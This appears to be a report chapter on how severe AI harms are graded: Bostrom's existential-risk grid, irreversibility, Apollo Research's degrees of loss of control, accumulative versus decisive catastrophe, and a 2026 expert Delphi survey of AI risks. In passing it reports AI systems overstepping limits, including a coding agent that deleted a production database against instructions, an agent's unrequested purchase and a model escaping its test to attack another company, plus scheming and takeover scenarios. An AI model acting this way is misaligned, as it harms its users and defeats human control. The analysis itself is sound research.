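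The CrowdStrike outage is the only counterexample that meets the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, because Knight Capital lost less than half that. By that definition of severe harm, the outage alone is enough to refute the safety case. But if severe harm means something that significantly harms humanity, DeepMind could answer that a few days of crashed computers don't qualify.

DeepMind's wider safety framework divides risks into misuse, AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). These are sources of harm, so the framework still doesn't specify outcomes, such as a blackout or an epidemic. The reviewers listed possible outcomes themselves, including attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological weapons and disruption of the financial system. A developer would need different evidence to rule out each one.

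They also found that DeepMind had published no analysis of criticality, which in car safety combines how severe a failure would be, how exposed people are to it and how well anyone could control it. Engineers use the result to decide how strong the evidence for safety must be. Barrett and his colleagues judged the criticality to be high, partly because Google has about 185,000 employees and the model might help run products such as Search and Android.

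The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had relied on the safety case when it released Gemini or had written it purely as research. If it was research, its vagueness did less damage. If DeepMind relied on it and a scheming model caused an accident that killed 40 people, nobody outside the company could say whether the accident had proved the safety case wrong.

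## Grading catastrophe: Bostrom's grid and degrees of loss of control

Under California's law, a disaster that kills 51 people and one that kills everyone can both count as catastrophic. Philosophers and AI safety researchers draw finer distinctions among extreme harms, mostly by asking whether humanity could recover.

### Bostrom's grid

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judges how serious a risk is by its scope, severity and probability. He plots scope against severity in a grid and notes that probability could be added as a third axis.

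Severity has three levels. People barely notice an imperceptible harm. An endurable harm is significant but doesn't completely ruin anyone's quality of life. A crushing harm kills people or drastically and permanently reduces their quality of life. Scope has five levels: personal, local, global, trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all, or almost all, future generations). Bostrom gives these examples for the lowest three levels of scope.

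| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Global warming by 0.01°C | Thinning of the ozone layer | A global tyranny that ends |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. On his grid, such a risk is at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity.

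Scope in Bostrom's grid combines breadth with time. His 2002 version used only the size of the group at risk and how badly each member would suffer, which gave six types of risk. *A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, uses ageing to explain why he later added generations to scope. Ageing affects every living person, but the human population as a whole doesn't grow old and die.

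Combining the two has odd results. The destruction of one Picasso painting has a wider scope than a global tyranny that ends, because later generations lose the painting too. The tyranny is far more severe, but Bostrom says only that risks become more serious towards the corner where both scope and severity are highest, so the grid doesn't rank a risk with wider scope against one with greater severity.

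Permanence is part of the definition because an existential catastrophe would destroy humanity's future. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought it was between the two wars. With today's population of about 8 billion, the last 1 per cent would be 80 million people, but their deaths would also prevent every later generation from existing.

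Bostrom estimates how many future lives would be lost if humanity went extinct. If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and each lives for about 100 years, at least 10¹⁶ people could still live, more than a million times the present population.

Extinction is only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never develops the technology it could have had, perhaps because civilisation collapses and can't rebuild. In flawed realisation, humanity develops the technology but permanently wastes most of the good that the technology could do. In subsequent ruination, humanity starts well but later permanently loses its good prospects. A global dictatorship that never fell could therefore be an existential catastrophe even if it didn't kill many people.

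Nobody living through such a dictatorship could be sure that it was permanent. Bostrom argues that a stagnant or repeatedly collapsing civilisation is more likely to either advance or die out over longer periods. An assessor can recognise extinction from a description, but has to predict centuries of history to tell an unrecoverable collapse from a very long one.

The grid also depends on Bostrom's ethical assumptions that the value of lives adds up, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Someone who counted only people alive today would still consider extinction terrible, but would see a much smaller gap between Parfit's two wars. Bostrom replies that other ethical views also support preventing extinction, including the view that humanity is a shared project that each generation should hand on, though he concedes that these views may give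 preventing extinction different degrees of priority.

"Endgame Philosophy", a chapter in the critical book *Calamity Theory*, objects that existential risk studies have paid strikingly little attention to research and activism on preventing genocide. Bostrom's grid shows how this could happen, since it classes genocide as crushing but only local. Genocides have happened many times and human extinction never has, but the grid leaves out probability, so it would be a mistake to read it as a list of priorities.

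### Why irreversibility deserves its own weight

Bostrom also gives a reason to avoid permanent outcomes that doesn't depend on counting future lives. People may be wrong about what is valuable, so they should preserve their ability to learn and change course. Economists had already made a similar argument about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible land development when its consequences were uncertain and information about them would arrive later.

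Suppose a town must decide whether to build on a wetland, and the decision affects two ten-year periods. Building earns the town €10 million in each period. The untouched wetland is worth €6 million in the first period. In the second, it will be worth €20 million if it protects the town from floods and €2 million if it doesn't. Both outcomes are equally likely, and scientists will know which is correct before the second period begins.

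| Plan | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | €10m | €10m | €20m |
| Preserve the wetland in both periods, whatever scientists find | €6m | €20m or €2m, average €11m | €17m |
| Preserve it now and decide when scientists know | €6m | €20m, or €10m from building; average €15m | €21m |

If the town ignored the chance to learn, it would build, because building is worth €20 million and preserving the wetland €17 million. But waiting lets the town keep the wetland if it is valuable and build if it isn't, which raises the value of preserving it now to €21 million. The extra €4 million is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

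The argument depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If scientists would never find out about the floods, the town should build now. If it could remove the buildings at no cost, it should also build now, because it would earn €10 million in the first period and could still choose the better use in the second, for a total of €25 million.

The town compares only averages, so it has a reason to wait even if it isn't especially afraid of bad outcomes. This supports rating irreversibility separately from severity. A severity rating measures how bad losing the wetland would be, while the €4 million is the value of being able to act on what people learn later.

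The same reasoning shows why irreversibility shouldn't have a fixed weight. A system that permanently deletes an unimportant file takes away almost nothing that anyone would later want. The weight should be larger when the stakes are high and people expect to learn a lot soon, as they do with new AI systems.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that in Arrow and Fisher's case, information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. But AI developers learn much of what they know about a model by building and testing it. If a company could discover a fault only by releasing a model to a few hundred users, a small release might be worth more than waiting.

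Caution can also do irreversible harm. The OECD notes that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be irreversible, for example when people invest in equipment that has only one use. A patient who dies because regulators delayed a good diagnostic tool can't benefit from it later. Bostrom makes the same point about humanity with his class of permanent stagnation, since never developing important technology would be a catastrophe too. The argument favours choices that people can still change, which sometimes means going ahead on a small scale.

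### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control over AI is one of the main routes to the extreme corner of Bostrom's grid, but people also use the term for much smaller events. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, compares two influential definitions. The EU's Code of Practice includes cases where people can no longer "reliably direct" a model. The *International AI Safety Report* requires AI systems to operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". A chatbot that ignores an instruction might meet the Code's definition, read literally, but it wouldn't meet the Safety Report's.

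Stix and her colleagues grade loss of control by severity and persistence. Severity combines how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm it has already started.

| Degree | Severity | Persistence | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Relatively easy to contain | Less than about $1.4 billion in damage |
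| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | Between the other two |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal, such as human extinction | Impossible to contain | Existential catastrophe |

The $1.4 billion comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost $1 billion or more. Stix and colleagues adjusted that $1 billion for inflation. The result is close to California's $1 billion threshold for property damage.

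To find out what researchers mean by loss of control, the team reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions. Only 12 were detailed enough to estimate their economic cost. Four of these ended in human extinction. The other eight were bounded: two pandemics, two disruptions of critical infrastructure, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation. The least costly came to about $30 billion, so all 12 were far too costly to count as deviations.

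The team converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

The logarithm compresses large differences in cost. The $1.4 billion boundary scores 62, the $30 billion scenario 71 and extinction 100. An accident that cost about $23 million would score 50. Bounded loss of control runs from 62 to 100, a range in which costs differ by a factor of nearly 400,000. An official who learned only that an event was "bounded" would know very little about how much to spend on preventing it.

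Persistence is hard to estimate, so Stix and colleagues used the same economic figure for both axes of the graph, which gives each scenario equal scores for severity and persistence. They think the two are roughly equivalent for these 12 cases, but this method couldn't reveal a case where they differ. For example, a faulty system might cause $5 billion of damage in an hour before an engineer switched it off, while another might copy itself from server to server for years and do almost no damage.

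Persistence also differs from irreversibility. The paper compares it to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which leaves the fallen ones on the floor. If an AI system released a poison that killed 1,000 people and operators shut it down within minutes, the event's persistence would be low, but nobody could bring the victims back. Emergency services can use the scale to judge how hard an event will be to stop, but not what the survivors can recover.

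Money is a convenient measure but a poor one for deaths. Valuing extinction at $550 trillion works out to about $69,000 for each of 8 billion people. A disaster in a poor country, where buildings cost less and wages are lower, would also score lower than a similar one in a rich country. The team reduced this problem by assuming that scenarios with no clear location happened in the United States. They suggest that later researchers could measure effects on health or well-being instead.

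Recent failures mostly rank as deviations. Stix and colleagues cite an AI coding system that deleted a company's production database after people had told it not to change anything, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Judged by cost, the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would also be a deviation, unless the damage exceeded $1.4 billion. But it was a more worrying failure of control than an unwanted purchase, because a model got out of its test and attacked another company.

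Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control, to keep people from treating every malfunction as an emergency. They also warn that some deviations may be early signs of something worse, and that people may not notice when they lose control. Their scale would give those early signs the lowest priority, as do incident scales that grade only harm already done.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

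Stix and colleagues left out scenarios in which people gradually lose power to AI because these outcomes were too uncertain for their method. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that gradual routes to catastrophe deserve as much study as sudden ones.

She calls the usual view the decisive hypothesis. In this view, an abrupt, large-scale event, typically the actions of an AI system far more capable than people, kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. In one well-known example, a system with the goal of making paperclips takes control of the world's resources to make more of them and gets rid of the people who might switch it off.

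In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until something triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh describes four steps. First, a disturbance begins, such as a fault in a trading program. Second, it spreads through connected systems. Third, the effects amplify each other, as when a bank's losses make its customers panic and the panic causes more losses. Finally, the whole system passes a threshold and changes suddenly.

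Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people riot because they no longer trust any source of information. Governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

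If this is possible, a harm's kind doesn't determine its magnitude. Manipulation, loss of privacy and unemployment are usually classed as social harms, which people treat as recoverable and separate from existential risk. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, they help cause an existential catastrophe. She doesn't claim that every social harm could do this, and chose the ones that could affect whole systems.

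The scenario is weaker evidence for her view than it first appears. She writes that a modest disturbance could trigger collapse once society is fragile enough, but the trigger in her example is an attack that blacks out three continents, which would be a disaster even in a healthy society. The scenario also includes AI-assisted biological weapons, which could cause a catastrophe without any build-up. A better test would be whether society could recover from the same attack if the earlier harms had not occurred.

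The earlier harms could matter a great deal if the answer is yes. Suppose the chance of such an attack in any decade is 1 in 100, and that a healthy society would fail to recover in 1 case in 10,000 and a weakened one in 1 case in 100. The risk of permanent collapse per decade is then 1 in 1,000,000 for the healthy society and 1 in 10,000 for the weakened one. Halving the chance of an attack would halve the weakened society's risk, but restoring its resilience would cut that risk by a factor of 100.

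These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Kasirzadeh leaves where the thresholds lie to other research and proposes computer simulations to study how the harms interact. Until someone has estimates, her argument justifies investigating the link between social harms and collapse, but not ranking any particular harm as existential.

She answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. But the pandemic is better evidence that harm can spread widely than that it can be permanent, since most economies recovered. Connected countries can also help each other recover by sending food, vaccines and engineers.

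The other objection is that the accumulative model is too complex to predict anything. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because it makes the model more realistic and can lead to better monitoring of warning signs. That is a good reason to monitor them, but a regulator would still not know how much unemployment or distrust is too much.

Earlier work also paid more attention to slow catastrophes than the contrast suggests. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence as AI takes over more of their roles, points out that Bostrom's 2002 work already included a "whimper", in which evolution slowly erodes humanity's potential or core values. His 2013 definition depends on the outcome, not its speed, so a slow collapse that nobody could reverse would be existential. The philosopher Toby Ord does define an existential catastrophe as a single decisive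 event, and Kasirzadeh says she is describing the dominant view, not every view. Her main addition is the claim that ordinary AI harms could together cause a slow existential collapse.

Other researchers have used the idea to argue for different priorities. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) links declining shared prosperity, impaired learning and unequal access to AI with polarisation and, eventually, catastrophic change. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to everyday conversations with chatbots. Each reply to a distressed user may be sympathetic and follow every rule, yet the conversations together may make the user worse. The paper presents this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens in every system.

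Almost any harm can lead to extinction in a story with enough steps, so an argument for raising a harm's priority on those grounds should estimate how likely each step is. Such an argument may also be unnecessary, since mass unemployment or worsening mental illness would deserve attention even if civilisation were certain to survive them.

| | A: stereotyped images | B: Dutch childcare benefit | C: loss of control |
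|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's grid | Global, but imperceptible or endurable | Local and mostly endurable | Global and crushing; existential if humanity can't recover |
| Apollo Research's degrees | Not a loss of control | Not a loss of control, since officials stopped the payments | Bounded, or strict if everyone dies |
| Kasirzadeh's hypotheses | At most a small contribution to accumulating harm | A rights violation that could weaken trust in the state | Decisive if it happens suddenly |

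### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Bostrom calculates that if 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 10⁸ lives on average, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. He therefore proposes a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

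Critics object that under this reasoning, tiny chances of vast losses outweigh every other concern. Suppose a government can either prevent another benefits scandal, which would certainly protect 40,000 households, or fund a project that might reduce the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. The arithmetic favours the project by an enormous margin. But nobody could tell whether the project had that effect, a thousandth of it or none, and some projects might even increase the risk. Budget decisions would then depend on who claimed the largest number of future lives.

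Bostrom accepts part of this objection. He presents maxipok as a guide for people who want to help humanity in general, and writes that it does not always hold. He also acknowledges unresolved problems with theories that add up value when probabilities are extremely small or values are infinite.

His defenders' stronger reply is that the probability of catastrophe may not be tiny. Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question typically estimate a total existential risk of 10 to 20 per cent this century, though he stresses that these estimates are subjective. Participants in the 2026 survey of 272 experts also gave some AI risks a more than negligible chance of catastrophic harm. Even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would mean 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, so there would be no need to count future generations.

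However, this reply concerns the size of the whole risk, and budgets fund particular projects. Even if the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, a given research grant might do almost nothing to reduce it, so the grant's supporters still have to show how it would.

Very small estimates are also less reliable than they look, as Bostrom points out. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis is seriously mistaken. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 when the analysis is mistaken, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. This is a good reason not to dismiss a risk just because one calculation makes it look negligible. The same doubt applies to calculations of how much a project would help.

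An assessor can limit the problem by ranking risks twice, once counting only people alive today and once including future generations. Risks that come first in both rankings are strong candidates for funding. If a risk comes first only because of 10¹⁶ possible lives and a guessed probability, decision-makers should know that before they cut other spending to fund it.

### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

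Other critics are concerned less with the arithmetic than with how much attention future catastrophes receive. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public debates about risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out this "distraction argument" formally. The argument's first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to focus on laws for future AI. The other premise is that these effects would distract people from present harms.

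Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the claim about investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. As for the influence of executives, they note that many academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

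In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI reduce people's concern about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total.

| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
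| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

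Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

Warnings about extinction made participants rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3. The effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent.

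| Rating of immediate harms after headlines about extinction | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, Study 1 (5-point scale) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, Study 3 (5-point scale) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood, Study 2 (10-point scale) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, Study 3 (10-point scale) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, Study 2 (10-point scale) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, Study 3 (10-point scale) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

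A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they had planned to test 69 hypotheses, and some would probably have looked significant by chance. Only the fall in perceived impact in Study 2 supports the distraction argument. Its p-value was just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the fall did not recur in the larger Study 3.

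Overall, participants were more worried about immediate harms than existential ones, as measured by how capable they thought AI was of causing each and how likely they thought each was. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. The question asked only how "significant" the impact would be and gave no anchors, so a participant could give extinction and biased hiring software similar scores without thinking them equally bad.

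The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care much less about present harms, but they don't show what happens after years of such coverage. Participants could also raise their ratings of both kinds of risk, whereas a regulator with 50 staff has to divide them between the two. Hoes drew a modest conclusion in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

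The EU's Code of Practice is better evidence for the critics' view. Its drafters required companies to fully assess loss of control but let them decide whether discrimination needed a full assessment. They set these different legal duties even though voters were concerned about discrimination. But the drafters also relied on the wording of the AI Act, so it isn't clear that talk of extinction caused the choice. Researchers could test this more directly by comparing how regulators, funders and newspapers divided their money and time before and after extinction warnings became common.

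Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when messages focus on closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental illness. Several of the researchers work for advocacy or campaign organisations, which have experience of persuading people but also an interest in the result. If the paper's argument is right, people who mainly fear extinction have a reason to talk more about present harms.

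Bostrom worried that governments might use speculative dangers to justify oppressive security measures. He once suggested that people might deliberately keep their total concern about risk roughly constant while giving existential risk a larger share, so that they worried less about smaller disasters, such as a terrorist attack that kills a few thousand people. Hoes and Gilardi's participants did not make this trade, since their concern about extinction rose without a consistent fall in their concern about immediate harms.

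## The 2026 Delphi study: 24 AI risks ranked by severity

In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries how bad each of the 24 types of AI risk in a taxonomy could get by 2030. They published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts answered on an anchored scale, whereas Hoes and Gilardi had asked the public how significant AI's harms would be but gave no anchors for the answers.

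### How the experts rated the risks

The 24 types come from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Its developers, led by Peter Slattery, collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and found that most of the risks fitted into 24 types. They grouped the types into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity (three types), privacy and security (two), misinformation (two), malicious actors and misuse (three), human–computer interaction (two), socioeconomic and environmental harm (six), and AI system safety, failures and limitations (six).

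These risks are harms in different senses. Loss of privacy is something people suffer, lack of transparency is a property of a system, and competitive dynamics and governance failure are conditions that make other harms more likely.

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Anonymity makes experts less likely to defer to well-known colleagues, and repeating the questions clears up disagreements that come only from misunderstood questions. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all three.

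To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people from its own list and through referrals, and 163 took part. The other participants came through an open form and professional networks. University staff were the largest group, and only nine participants worked for frontier AI companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the team reports the bank did not influence the analysis.

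Experts chose their own areas of expertise and rated the severity only of risks in those areas, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was. Someone who thought a risk would probably cause modest damage but might cause a disaster could put 70 points on a middle level and 10 on the top one.

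Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no AI-specific mitigations. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### The anchors

The five levels are adapted from Mylius's scale for AI incidents, with anchors for ten areas of harm. The table shows four of these areas.

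| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Environment | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor, reversible damage at most | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Mostly or partly reversible damage | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Long-term or ecosystem-level damage | Systematic voter suppression |
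| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Ecosystem collapse or irreversible habitat damage | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Devastation of a continent or global ecological collapse | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The other six areas are infrastructure, property, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, and privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to rate any risk that could cause several types of harm at the highest level that applied.

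### The five highest risks

The team ranked the risks by mean severity, which is the average level, from 1 to 5, weighted by the experts' points. It also published the average number of points on the catastrophic level as the chance of catastrophe. The top five under business as usual were:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
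| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to attack others. Competitive dynamics is a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Power centralisation means that owners of powerful AI gain wealth and control at everyone else's expense. False information covers errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, and deliberate propaganda is a separate category.

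The first and fifth risks are only 0.05 points apart on a scale from 1 to 5. Each average chance of catastrophe has an interval showing how much it might vary with a different selection of experts, and the interval for dangerous capabilities overlaps with those of the other four risks. It is safer to treat the five as a group than to call one definitely worse than another. The gaps may also partly reflect who answered, since 120 participants listed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 68 in competitive dynamics.

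Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual.

### One set of answers, several orders

Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tie for first by mean severity, but competitive dynamics ranks only fourth of the five by chance of catastrophe. Two risks can have the same mean severity when one has a larger chance of disaster and the other has a worse typical outcome.

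The published figures allow a rough calculation of that typical outcome. If a risk has mean severity m and a chance of catastrophe p, its average severity when no catastrophe occurs is

(m − 5p) / (1 − p).

Without catastrophic outcomes, the mean severity of false information is (3.44 − 0.64) / 0.872, or 3.21. Competitive dynamics scores 3.19, power centralisation 3.13, weapons and cyberattacks 3.09, and dangerous capabilities 3.08. This is exactly the reverse of the order by chance of catastrophe. Much of the reversal is arithmetic, because when risks have nearly equal overall means, those with a higher chance of catastrophe must have milder outcomes otherwise. Still, a ministry worried mainly about disasters would start with dangerous capabilities, while one worried about the damage expected in an ordinary year might start with false information.

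AI misalignment did not reach the top five by mean severity, although its chance of catastrophe was about 17 per cent, well above that of false information. The table uses invented distributions that fit these results to show how the order can change depending on the measure.

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 1% | 14% | 38% | 34% | 13% | 3.44 |
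| Misalignment | 6% | 18% | 33% | 26% | 17% | 3.30 |

False information leads misalignment by 0.14 points if the severity levels count as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a catastrophe counts as 10 instead of 5, misalignment leads 4.15 to 4.09. The two risks tie when a catastrophe counts as 8.5, so their order depends on whether a catastrophe is more than about twice as bad as a severe harm, which counts as 4.

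The step from severe to catastrophic is clearly large when measured in deaths, because the catastrophic level starts at a million and the severe level can include an accident that kills a few hundred people. The difference is less clear for damage to democracy, since an authoritarian takeover already counts as severe. The mean gives this step no more weight than the step from negligible to minor, which is hard to defend when the levels differ so much in size.

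The paper ranks its top five risks by mean severity, but the team's interactive chart in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* by default sorts risks by their chance of catastrophe. Letting readers switch between the two orders is helpful, provided they realise that the choice affects the ranking.

### What worries experts most

The team also asked all the experts to choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most over the five years. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* shows the resulting ranking in a separate chart. Unlike the severity ratings, this ranking includes experts' views on risks outside their own fields.

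| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If each expert had chosen three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5 per cent of experts would have chosen any given risk. The leading risk got only about twice that share, so the experts did not agree on a single top concern.

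Three of these risks are also in the top five by mean severity, where disinformation and loss of consensus reality (people no longer sharing a common view of the facts) replace competitive dynamics and false information. All three information risks concern false beliefs, but the taxonomy separates them by how the beliefs arise. Combining them into one category would probably move it to the top of the list of concerns without any change in opinion, so a ranking of risk categories depends on how the taxonomy divides them.

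Overreliance on AI differs most between the two lists, ranking eighth among the experts' concerns but 20th by mean severity. The researchers suggest that people may give more weight to prominent risks outside their fields, or may care about things the severity scale doesn't measure.

Some of the experts' comments support the second explanation. One participant chose overreliance because it develops silently, reinforces itself and is very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. The same person deliberately left out likely risks that governments and companies would probably bring under control. Another chose loss of human agency partly because few people would work on it, even though the next five years might offer the best chance to prevent the worst outcomes. Irreversibility and neglect are reasons to act early, but a rating of how much damage will occur by 2030 doesn't capture either.

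### What mitigation changes

Pragmatic mitigations reduced mean severity for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The ranking by chance of catastrophe changed more. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 16.6 to 7 per cent, and the chance from misalignment fell to 9 per cent. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at about 12 per cent. Power centralisation was at about 11 per cent, as was inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent.

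The researchers offer three explanations for why some risks fell further than others. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work to reduce them may already have begun, or the risks may have started higher and had further to fall. The last explanation is incomplete, because competitive dynamics started below power centralisation and still fell further.

The participants' comments make the difference plausible. One argued that developers could ease the race by setting up a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, that would set minimum safety standards and police its members. Companies also have reasons to avoid an accident that would turn the public against them. By contrast, another participant considered power centralisation the most stubborn risk because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to benefit from centralised power.

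However, the experts may have had very different policies in mind. One expert on misalignment included two major changes, slower AI progress and compulsory internal security at AI companies. Another objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that the nuclear industry doesn't cut costs on safety and that AI needs a similar approach. The team kept the description short because it feared a specific budget would bias the answers, but concedes that the brevity added noise.

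Habit may also have affected the estimates. One participant wondered how much bias there was in lowering an estimate by a round figure such as 5 or 10 points. Such a habit could explain the drops of 8 to 10 points that the team reported for four of the high-risk categories, but so could real agreement about the effect of mitigation.

The study doesn't show which risks deserve the most money. To prevent as much harm as possible, a fund would need to know what each measure costs and how well it works, and the team did not ask about either. Competitive dynamics responds well to modest efforts, so it might be the best investment, or it might need little extra money.

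### Slow harms near the top

Discussions of catastrophic risk usually focus on sudden disasters, but environmental harm, inequality and power centralisation also remain near the top of the study's ranking after mitigation. So do dangerous capabilities and weapons, and misalignment still has a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe. These results only partly support the trade publication PPC Land, which argued in *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* that the study should shift attention from science-fiction scenarios to structural harms that accumulate slowly.

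The scale's design helps explain the mixture. Its top level has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills two million people gets the same rating as one that kills everyone. A tiny chance of extinction therefore can't dominate the other risks, as it can in Bostrom's arithmetic. This makes a balanced ranking more likely, but the ranking can't reflect the view that extinction is far worse than any other outcome.

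The severity scale also has anchors for money and politics, so a harm can count as catastrophic without killing anyone. Inequality qualifies if it causes a loss of $100 billion, and a global authoritarian lock-in also qualifies.

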